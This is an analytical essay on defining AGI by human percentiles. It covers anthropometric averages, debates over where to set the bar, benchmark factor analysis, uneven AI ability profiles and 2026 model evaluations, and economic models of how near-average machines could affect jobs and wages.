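The Air Force scientist Gilbert Daniels found the same problem with body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), he chose ten measurements that matter for designing clothes, such as height, chest, sleeve length and waist, from data on 4,063 American airmen. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most of the measurements, about a quarter of the men were approximately average.

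He then eliminated men one measurement at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were about average in height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 had average sleeves too. Adding crotch height left 73 men, trunk 28, hips 12, neck 6, waist 3 and thighs 2. Neither of the last two men was average in crotch length, the tenth measurement.

Seventy years later, Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, using a slightly wider definition of average. They found that three of 6,068 members of the US military, or about one in 2,000, were average on all ten measurements, and that none of 2,391 civilians were.

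A man with very long arms failed Daniels's test, whereas a person with a very good memory would pass any bar for memory in a definition of AGI. This is why one person in 11 can be above the median in all ten abilities, while almost nobody is close to the average in all ten measurements. But both results count against treating "the typical human" as a person whom a machine could equal, because a list of ten medians describes hardly anyone. A machine that matched all ten exactly would have a much more even profile than nearly all the people who supplied the data.

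Daniels recommended that designers work with the range of human sizes rather than the average man. A doorway the height of the average man would make about half of all men stoop, while one built for a man of six feet one inch (1.85 metres) would let 95% of them through upright. The designer has to decide what share of people the doorway should fit, which depends on what the doorway is for. Sailors might put up with a low hatch on a submarine, but a doorway that low would be a nuisance in a hospital.

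### Must a bar include most humans?

Legg thought it a sign of progress that some people now wanted a bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". The remark suggests an argument, which others have made at greater length:

1. Nearly all people have general intelligence.
2. If people can have general intelligence without a certain ability, so can a machine.
3. Most people lack the abilities of the best humans.
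4. "AGI" should mean general intelligence in a machine.

It follows that a definition of AGI should not require abilities that most people lack, such as those of the best humans. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of its four premises, and critics have challenged all of them.

**Is there a fixed human standard?** Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that there isn't, because people differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools. He adds that nobody has settled which tasks to use, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power to allow. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot serve as a definition. A reader of Todd's article similarly noted that an expert can do far more mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical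 software.

This is a good objection to the bare phrase "human-level". But the premise that nearly all people have general intelligence doesn't depend on there being a standard human, just as nearly all adults can walk although they walk at different speeds. Researchers who want a standard can create one, as Burnell and colleagues propose to do by giving people and machines the same instructions and tools.

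Majumdar's alternative requires similar choices. He would call a system AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance and a resource budget. One of his measures is the score a system reaches on all but a small share of the tasks, which lies between averaging the results and requiring success on every task. But someone still has to decide how small that share should be and what score is good enough, and the abilities of real people are an obvious guide.

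Marcus thinks Legg's bar is too low, and compares it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He expects more of machines than of people. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but he would never buy a calculator that was only better than the average human, or even the best one, because a calculator should be right every time. He wants an AGI to recognize which tasks it can do, do those when asked, and decline the rest.

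The calculator example shows that human percentiles are a poor way to express reliability. Even the best human calculators make mistakes, so matching them would not guarantee the reliability Marcus wants. Reliability is also different from generality. A calculator is reliable but does only one thing, while a careless, forgetful person can still run a household, tell jokes and learn a new job. Marcus has good reason to demand reliability from machines people will depend on, but he has not shown that an unreliable machine lacks general intelligence, since unreliable people have it.

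Legg and Marcus also disagree about who changed the standard for AGI. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive. His five criteria were understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Untrained people can follow films and novels and cook, but few can write such a program or formalise a proof. Marcus recalls that the field generally found these criteria reasonable and concludes that Legg lowered the standard afterwards.

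Legg's standard was not new, however. Morris and colleagues trace a definition based on the cognitive tasks that people can typically do to his earlier work, though Legg was one of their co-authors, so the attribution is not independent. Marcus's 2022 definition requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" without specifying which humans. In 2025 he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the bar at a well-educated adult. That bar is higher than Legg's and includes a test of whether a system avoids making up facts, but it is well below the standard of a calculator.

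Most people lack many modest abilities. Most don't know the rules of chess, for example, but it would be odd to call a machine an AGI if it could not learn to play a passable game. As a compromise, one online commenter proposed comparing the machine with the median person after a month's training in each task that can be done at a computer. Another suggested giving both the person and the machine whatever training the task normally requires. Andrew Ng's test in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026) also allows for training, but it compares the machine with skilled professionals. A judge sets work tasks over several days, possibly after a period of instruction, for a machine or a professional using a computer with internet access.

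Training helps to separate what people have not learned from what they could not learn, so it is better than comparing machines with untrained adults. But the result then depends heavily on how long the training lasts. After a month, a median beginner could play a modest game of chess but could not translate a contract from Japanese. And if there are a thousand tasks, a month for each would take one person 83 years. She would have forgotten most of the early ones by then, so no actual person would have all the skills at once. The compromise makes more sense as a test of learning, in which the examiner picks a few tasks at random and the machine has to learn those.

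Most people do lack the abilities of the best, but the argument based on this premise also rules out bars that its supporters accept. Legg's 2023 definition requires better than typical performance on virtually all tasks. If "virtually all" means nine abilities out of ten, only about 18% of people would pass, so his bar excludes most humans. For half of all people to pass in all ten abilities, the cut-off in each would have to fall to about the 14th percentile, and for nine people out of ten to pass, to about the 2nd.

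Legg's later idea of minimal AGI does better, because it requires only what most people can do. Suppose that 90% of people can do each of ten ordinary tasks, and that the underlying abilities again have correlations of 0.5. About 60% of people can then do all ten, but only about a quarter can do all of a hundred such tasks. If the list of tasks is long, a definition meant to include most humans therefore has to allow some failures, even if most people can do each task.

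**Should "AGI" mean no more than general intelligence?** The online commenter who would exclude most humans, because only exceptional people do the interesting things, also appeals to how people use the word. People have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, the commenter argues, so they will assume the term means a machine capable of that. Todd also finds it uninteresting that a machine can beat randomly chosen people, since employers don't hire at random. He sees a practical reason for a demanding bar. A machine with a narrower range than a person remains a tool, while one with almost the full human range could act on its own and might transform the economy or take power from humans.

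One reply is that many of the most serious warnings were about superintelligence, which already has its own name. If AGI also means a machine that equals the best humans at everything, the two terms will mean nearly the same thing, as they do for Yampolskiy. Exceptional achievement is also a poor sign of generality. For example, Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, as superhuman but narrow.

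The commenter is right that a bar most people can pass gives little warning of what exceptional people, or machines like them, might do. But a government that wants such a warning can test for exceptional abilities directly. If it fears a machine that could do the work of the best virologists, it should compare machines with the best virologists, whether or not anyone calls such a machine AGI.

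## Why a human percentile means something different for a machine

If a woman scores as well as the best virologists on a written virology exam, an employer can assume she has many abilities the exam did not test. She can almost certainly read a graph, remember for days what a colleague told her, and tell when a visitor is joking. A machine with the same score might fail at any of these.

### What one score predicts

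Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so a person who scores high on one is unlikely to score very low on another. If the correlation between two abilities is 0.5, about 12% of people at the 98th percentile on the first fall below the median on the second, and about one in 900 is in the bottom 5%.

These odds come from data about people and may not hold for machines. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that employers test for abilities that differ between applicants, because they assume all adults can perceive, reason and communicate. Employers can't assume the same of machines, which have no human childhood or evolutionary history. A machine's training text may also contain the test. A language model that has read many versions of the story about the doll, the marble and the basket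 may answer correctly and still misjudge what real people believe in a new situation.

A model can succeed at a hard task and still fail at an easier part of it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but many of the positions on it were impossible. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board, but would have checked that the app let people practise chess. The researchers acknowledge that newer models may no longer have this fault.

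A model and a group of people can also get the same score but fail in different patterns. Mineault and colleagues compare the length of task at which someone succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which they succeed half the time. The 80% length is about 0.2 times the 50% length for models since GPT-4, and 0.04 times for people. So if a model and a group of people both succeed at half of all ten-hour tasks, the model reaches 80% on two-hour tasks and the people only on 24-minute ones. On longer tasks, the people do better. If success declines along a Weibull curve, a standard shape for failure over time, the people would complete about 21% of hundred-hour tasks and the model about 3%. Part of this contrast may reflect differences between people, since those who lack the skill fail early and the rest keep going.

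### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

Researchers have looked for a g factor in machines by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard sets of problems for AI, as the tests. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between those benchmarks was 0.73. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60% that is usual in people, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill with unfamiliar problems.

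Later work has found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In the data behind *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, and two weaker factors also appear. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

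Much of this comes from differences in release date. If a school tested all its pupils from age five to eighteen, vocabulary and long jump scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at both. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement with release date, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining share may partly reflect training on much the same text and companies all working towards the same benchmarks.

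Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that such factors depend heavily on which models and benchmarks a researcher includes. They instead rated more than 16,000 test questions for difficulty on 18 scales, so that one model's profile does not depend on any other model. Among 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while logic, quantitative reasoning and the understanding of other minds improved in models that reason step by step before they answer. Developers can therefore raise some abilities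 more than others.

### Correlated across models, uneven within each one

Even if scores on two tasks correlate perfectly across models, a single model can be better at one task than the other, relative to people. Suppose three models take a test of algebra and a test of loading a dishwasher with a robot arm. The table shows their scores in standard deviations above or below the human average.

| Model | Algebra | Loading a dishwasher |
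|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −4 |
| B | +2 | −3 |
| C | +3 | −2 |

Among the three models, the ones better at algebra are also better at loading a dishwasher. The correlation is 1, and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet relative to people, each model is five standard deviations better at algebra than at loading a dishwasher. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts the models' average on each test. It would give the same result if each model were as good at loading a dishwasher as it is at algebra.

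Such a gap would be very rare among people. The average person is average at both tasks by definition, since people set the scale. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1, so only about one person in 1.7 million would have a gap of five standard deviations. The correlation limits how uneven people are in a way that the same correlation among machines does not.

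Prunty and colleagues directly measured the ability profiles of six AI systems and found larger differences between abilities than between model families. The systems shared the same strengths and weaknesses, which Mineault and colleagues attribute to training data. Text and code record people's conclusions much more often than how they noticed a mistake or why they dropped a plan, so models learn the skills of noticing mistakes and dropping plans less well.

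### Uneven results in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a mixed record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. The AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of routine business procedures. But percentages on different tests are not comparable, because a score of 41% could be better than any human's on one test and worse than a trainee's on another. Scores also depend on the version of the test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69% for the same model with its own version of AutomationBench.

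### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark co-designed by François Chollet, does have human data. It consists of 135 small games on a coloured grid, without words, numbers or instructions, so the player must work out the goal and rules by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a machine that takes 100 actions on a level with a human baseline of 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%.

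The best model in March 2026 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that determines which tools a model has and what it remembers between requests. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. OpenAI's harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. People taking the test keep their train of thought, so the higher score, from OpenAI's harness, comes from conditions closer to theirs. ARC Prize also publishes the lower score because it gives every company's model the same interface and expects a future AGI to manage with it.

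A low score can mislead in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 after it had already solved an open mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company changed what the model retained. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

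With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize takes this median only among players who completed the level, so the "median human" is better than the term suggests. If ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, ARC Prize's rule sets the baseline at 40. The player who took 40 actions did better than seven of the ten.

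The claim that people can solve 100% of the games also describes the whole panel rather than any one member. At least two people solved each game, but only 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded, according to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra is therefore well above the typical person at these games. Its best run cost about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

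### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

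Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and expected that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That is reasonable if intelligence comes in degrees, but it is a prediction about how people will use a word. Huang had already announced in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, so he has dated its arrival at least twice. Huang also has money at stake, since Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out.

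Unlike the AGI Society, The Next Web says Brockman did use a definition, the one in OpenAI's charter. If so, the claim is hard to defend. The charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Astra did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. One test, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found good results in several areas and no direct evaluation of Astra in others. It also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Around the time of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.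 A stronger, unreleased model had found the solution, and Astra had only put it into a form a computer could check.

This warning matters because a list of everything AI can do includes a skill if any one system has it. Readers may imagine a single machine with all of these skills, much as they might imagine one person with every Olympic record.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given how uneven these systems are. One such failure would not settle whether Astra is AGI, since many healthy adults also do very badly on at least one test. Many such failures, or one in something as basic as forming new memories, would be much stronger evidence that it isn't.

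Whether Brockman and Huang were right depends on the definition of AGI. Astra can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar games, which satisfies definitions that require only modest ability across many tasks. Other definitions require at least median human performance in every faculty, and nobody has published the comparison with people needed to tell whether Astra meets them.

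### When the weakest ability reaches the median

A machine at the human median in its weakest ability would be far above it in most others. Suppose a machine has ten abilities, with these scores in standard deviations from the human average:

−3, −1, 0, 0, +1, +2, +2, +3, +4, +5

If every ability improves by three standard deviations, the machine's weakest ability reaches the human median and its second weakest reaches about the 98th percentile. On each of the next two, only about one person in 740 could match the machine, and on each of the other six, hardly anyone could.

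The size of this effect depends on how uneven the profile is. On average, the lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations below the curve's mean. If a machine's ten abilities vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 2 on the human scale, that average will be about 3.1 human standard deviations above the human mean when the weakest ability reaches the human mean. Only about one person in 1,000 is that good at any given task. A typical person's abilities vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 if each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. Someone whose weakest ability is at the human mean therefore has an average only about 1.1 standard deviations above it, which is impressive but not superhuman.

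Developers might instead work only on the weaknesses. If they raised the scores of −3 and −1 to zero and changed nothing else, six of the ten abilities would still be above the human median, three of them at or above a level that only one person in 740 reaches. To build a machine with an ordinary human profile, they would have to reduce abilities it already had.

A machine that matches the median adult in every ability may be close to superintelligence in practice. That standard is modest for each ability separately, but a machine with uneven abilities will have passed the best humans in many fields by the time its weakest ability reaches the median.

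### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They deal only with other humans in everyday life, so they picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a longer line that also included a mouse and a chimpanzee. He put the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on it, because their brains have the same parts and differ only in something like tuning. If he is right, a machine that moves steadily along the line will pass quickly from one to the other, and it hardly matters where in the human range a definition of AGI sets its threshold.

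A small difference between two brains can go with a large difference in what they achieve. A chess champion's brain is built much like a beginner's, yet the champion will win every game. The anatomical similarity of human brains therefore doesn't show how long machines will take to cross the human range. Finding that out requires looking at machines' results on actual tasks.

AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, has collected such results. By its estimates, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess, over 30 years to do the same in Go, and about 21 years to go from beginner to professional level in the video game StarCraft. But they took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting photographs into categories. Yudkowsky's picture fits progress in sorting photographs much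 better than progress in board games.

Machines have mostly reached human level quickly on recent benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues note that handwriting and speech recognition each took close to 20 years from the first benchmarks to human-level results, while recent language and reasoning benchmarks have taken about two. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from under 1% to beyond the human baseline in about four months. These short times exaggerate the trend a little, because they are measured from a benchmark's publication, and researchers may publish a benchmark when machines are already close to solving it. On ARC-AGI-3, part of the jump came from letting models keep their reasoning.

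People differ enormously in mathematical ability, yet in less than five years AI went from doing worse than a competent schoolchild to producing results that no mathematician had achieved. In 2022 Google's PaLM, then one of the strongest language models, got over 40% of a set of school word problems wrong. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students of each country, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and systems from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold in 2025. OpenAI reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

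### When the choice of bar changes the date

Raising a bar delays a machine's success by the distance between the old bar and the new one, divided by the machine's rate of improvement. The median and the 99th percentile are 2.33 standard deviations apart. A machine that gains two standard deviations a year in some ability would reach the 99th percentile 14 months after the median, while one that gains 0.1 a year would take 23 years.

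In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat a human opponent in a chess tournament, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Two forecasters who used these events to define human-level chess would have disagreed by 30 years about when machines reached it. In olympiad mathematics, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard one year after the silver.

The same reasoning applies to definitions that set a task length. Mineault and colleagues cite a finding that the length of programming task AI can complete doubles every seven months. One definition might require AI to complete tasks that take a person a day, or about 8 hours, and another might require tasks that take a month, or about 160 working hours. The longer tasks are 20 times the length of the shorter ones, which is about 4.3 doublings, so at that rate AI would meet the second definition about two and a half years after the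 first.

When a definition covers many abilities, the ability that is slowest to improve can affect when a machine meets the definition more than the choice of percentile does. Suppose a machine is beyond the 99th percentile in nine abilities out of ten and one standard deviation below the median in the tenth. The table shows how long it would take to meet three definitions if the tenth ability improves quickly or slowly.

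| Definition of AGI | Gains 2 standard deviations a year | Gains 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile in nine of ten abilities | Already met | Already met |
| Median in all ten | 6 months | 10 years |
| 99th percentile in all ten | 20 months | 33 years |

In the first column, people who set different bars for AGI will agree within two years about whether it has arrived. In the second, one of them could announce AGI today and another a generation from now, even if both are right about what the machine can do. Controlling a robot's body has been among the slower abilities to improve for decades, so leaving physical work out of the usual definitions may have brought the date of AGI forward by more than the choice between average adults and experts as the bar.

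## Could a machine no better than a below-average worker reshape the economy?

Employers rarely need the best person in the world. A tax office keeps many clerks who are slower or less accurate than their colleagues, because their work is still worth having. The economic argument for a modest bar starts from this fact and has four steps:

1. People who are average or below average at their jobs do much of the world's paid work.
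2. Employers would give this work to a machine that did it equally well for less money.
3. A change on that scale would reshape the economy.
4. A definition of AGI therefore need not require a machine to exceed the best humans.

The more output varies between workers, the smaller the share produced by the less productive half. If output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, about what Hunter and colleagues found in simple jobs, the lower half produces 42% of the total. With a standard deviation of 48%, their estimate for very complex jobs, the share is 31%. If output follows a power law in which a fifth of workers produce four-fifths of the total, as might happen in research or entertainment, the lower half produces about 9%. The argument that a below-average machine could reshape the economy therefore starts out much stronger for clerical work than for writing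 novels.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the passage, which says that to pass, AI programs must be able to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the share of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

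The employment test sets a low bar within each job, since most people who keep their jobs do acceptable work, but no one person could meet it in every job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, rates this test as harder than Goertzel's, in which a robot must attend university classes and earn a degree.

The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter is stricter than Nilsson's test about performance, because machines must outperform people, but looser about the range of jobs, because it covers only "most economically valuable work". A machine that did every job acceptably but slightly worse than the people now doing it, at a third of the price, would pass Nilsson's test but not meet the charter's definition, even though it might take over most of the work. OpenAI's chief executive, however, has compared AGI with a median human.

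The word "most" is also unclear. An economy might have 60 jobs that pay $20,000 a year and 40 that pay $80,000. A machine that outperformed people in only the low-paid jobs would outperform them in most jobs, but those jobs would account for only 27% of the wages.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it. They point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI instead measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. OpenAI now puts less weight on the term. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that deal less with a future AGI and more with present questions of power.

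### What a cheap, slightly worse machine can replace

Suppose the workers in an occupation produce 100 units a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and each earns 100. A machine produces 90 units a year and costs 30.

In some jobs, each task needs one worker who is good enough, and extra workers can't make up for poor quality. In those jobs, the machine can match only the 31% of workers who produce less than 90.

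In other jobs, such as typing in addresses from paper forms, each worker's output adds to the total. The machine's output then costs 30/90 = 0.33 per unit, while a worker who produces x units costs 100/x per unit. The machine is cheaper than anyone who produces fewer than 300 units, which means everyone, since 300 is ten standard deviations above the average. To compete, an average worker would have to accept a wage of about 33, and a worker who produces 140 units a wage of about 47.

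The table adds two other machines.

| Machine's output | Its cost | Workers it can match one for one | Workers it undercuts if output adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2% | Everyone who produces less than 200, so practically all |
| 90 | 30 | 31% | Everyone who produces less than 300, so practically all |
| 130 | 150 | 93%, but it costs more than they do | Everyone who produces less than 87, or 25% |

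In an occupation where several workers' output can be added together, a cheap machine at the 2nd percentile would threaten nearly every job, while an expensive machine at the 93rd percentile would threaten a quarter of them. Price and whether the work can be divided matter as much as the percentile. If a definition of AGI specifies only a percentile, an employer, or a government worried about unemployment, can't use it to predict which of these situations to expect.

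### When mediocre work does not add up

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in a 1981 article on superstars why hiring more people often can't make up for lower quality. Hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for one outstanding performance. Most people would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives, because hiring two worse surgeons wouldn't give them the same result.

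However, many cheap attempts can sometimes produce one excellent result. If a machine has a 10% chance of writing a brilliant slogan, and its attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of writing at least one. This works only if someone can easily identify the best attempt and discard the rest. That is possible with mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but not with surgery, because a patient can't undo the failed operations.

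The best machines may take most of the market, as bestselling authors do, because a company can copy a better machine as easily as a worse one. Mediocre machines may reshape an occupation, but better ones will probably soon replace them unless the mediocre ones are much cheaper to run.

A second problem is that one weak part can spoil the whole product. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, the quality of each worker's step multiplies the value of everyone else's. Suppose a product is worth 1,000 if perfect, and five workers each do their step at a quality of 0.9. The product is then worth 0.9⁵ × 1,000, or about 590. If a machine that is 90% as good replaces one of the workers, the value falls to about 531. The employer loses 59 in value but saves 70 in wages, so the machine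 is just worth having. If a perfect product is worth 2,000, the loss is 118, which is more than the wages saved, so the employer should keep the worker. The theory therefore implies that slightly inferior machines spread first in the production of cheap products.

Tasks that a machine can't do limit how much it can speed up a job. If a job takes ten hours and a machine does seven of them almost instantly, one person can do at most 3.3 times as many such jobs, however fast the machine becomes. Programming may be an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The two figures would be consistent if writing code were about 36% of the work behind a release. Doing that part 2.8 times as fast would cut 100 hours of work to 77, which allows 1.3 times as many releases. Downloads did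 not rise to match, so some of the extra software may have been of little use.

An average output of 90 can also hide failures that an employer can't foresee. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares AI to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their time on the long spans, so they experience an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe should refuse to cross, even though the average span is within that limit. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but walkers still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones. Gans's remedy is to find out where the supports are. An employer who knows which tasks a machine does reliably can profit from it even if using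 it blindly would be too risky.

### If average minds are so valuable, why are many of them unemployed?

A sceptic in an online debate argued that the world already has billions of general intelligences, many available for less than two dollars an hour. If ordinary minds were valuable, employers would be competing for the hundreds of millions of capable people who can't find work. The sceptic concluded that a few million more ordinary minds would not help much, though a few dozen von Neumanns might. One reply was that machines with no more than human intelligence could still be faster, cheaper and better at working together.

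The reply is right that hiring an unemployed person differs from using a machine of equal ability. The person may live far away, speak another language or lack a work permit, and the employer has to train each new person separately. Suppose training one person for a job costs $20,000 and adapting a machine to it costs $2 million. The machine is more expensive for ten positions, the costs are equal at 100, and at 10,000 training people costs $200 million while adapting the machine still costs $2 million.

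But the sceptic has a point that demand is limited. A town with enough bookkeepers gains little from a thousand more, human or artificial. A large supply of cheap ordinary labour would lower the price of what it produces until something else, such as land, energy or expert judgement, limited production. That could still be an enormous change for people who now live by ordinary labour.

Economists often answer fears that machines will take people's work with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. The theory implies that people can have work even if machines do everything better. Say a machine can translate 20 pages or check 60 invoices in an hour, and a person can translate one page or check 20 invoices. For each page it translates, the machine gives up 3 invoices, while the person gives up 20. The person should therefore check invoices and leave the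 translating to the machine.

This gives the person a job, but it doesn't guarantee her a good wage. The machine could check her 20 invoices in 20 minutes. If an hour of machine time costs $30, an employer will pay her at most $10 an hour. If the price falls to $3, an employer will pay her at most $1, and she may be better off doing something else or be unable to live on her wage. Comparative advantage protects wages only while machine time is scarce or while people can do valuable things that machines can't. It is a good reply to the claim that machines must leave people with nothing to do, but it doesn't rule out a cheap, mediocre machine reshaping the economy.

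### Machines at different points in the range of human knowledge

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models what happens when machines that match different levels of human knowledge enter an economy. Each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve alone. Each solved problem produces one unit of output. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt the problems first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when workers get stuck.

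Each request for help uses up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.5 and the workers can solve half of their problems, one solver can support four of them. With a solver whose knowledge is 0.9, the team solves 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 problems. The same five people working alone would solve 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9.

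Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. The agents are so numerous that some have to work alone, so the price of hiring one equals what it produces alone. In the illustrations, h is 0.5 and knowledge is spread evenly across the population, so a person's knowledge equals their percentile. Without AI, the least knowledgeable 76% of people are workers and the rest are solvers. Ide and Talamàs place a "basic" AI at 0.425, slightly below the median person, and an "advanced" AI at 0.85. Their formulas give the following wages.

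| Person | Wage without AI | With AI at the 42.5th percentile | With AI at the 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Median | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The below-average machine cuts the wage of the least knowledgeable people by a quarter and that of the median person by a fifth. It competes with them for ordinary work and draws away the best solvers, who earn more by supporting machines. The remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable people and solve fewer problems. They do better with a more capable machine, because they can hire it as a solver. With these numbers, the least knowledgeable people gain only if the machine is above roughly the 71st percentile. People whose knowledge equals the machine's always lose, though total labour income rises in every case.

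The result also depends on what the machine is allowed to do. If it can only advise people, even the below-average machine raises the wage of the least knowledgeable to 0.43, but the economy produces less than it would with machines that work independently. A regulator who restricts independent machines would therefore be giving up some output for more equality.

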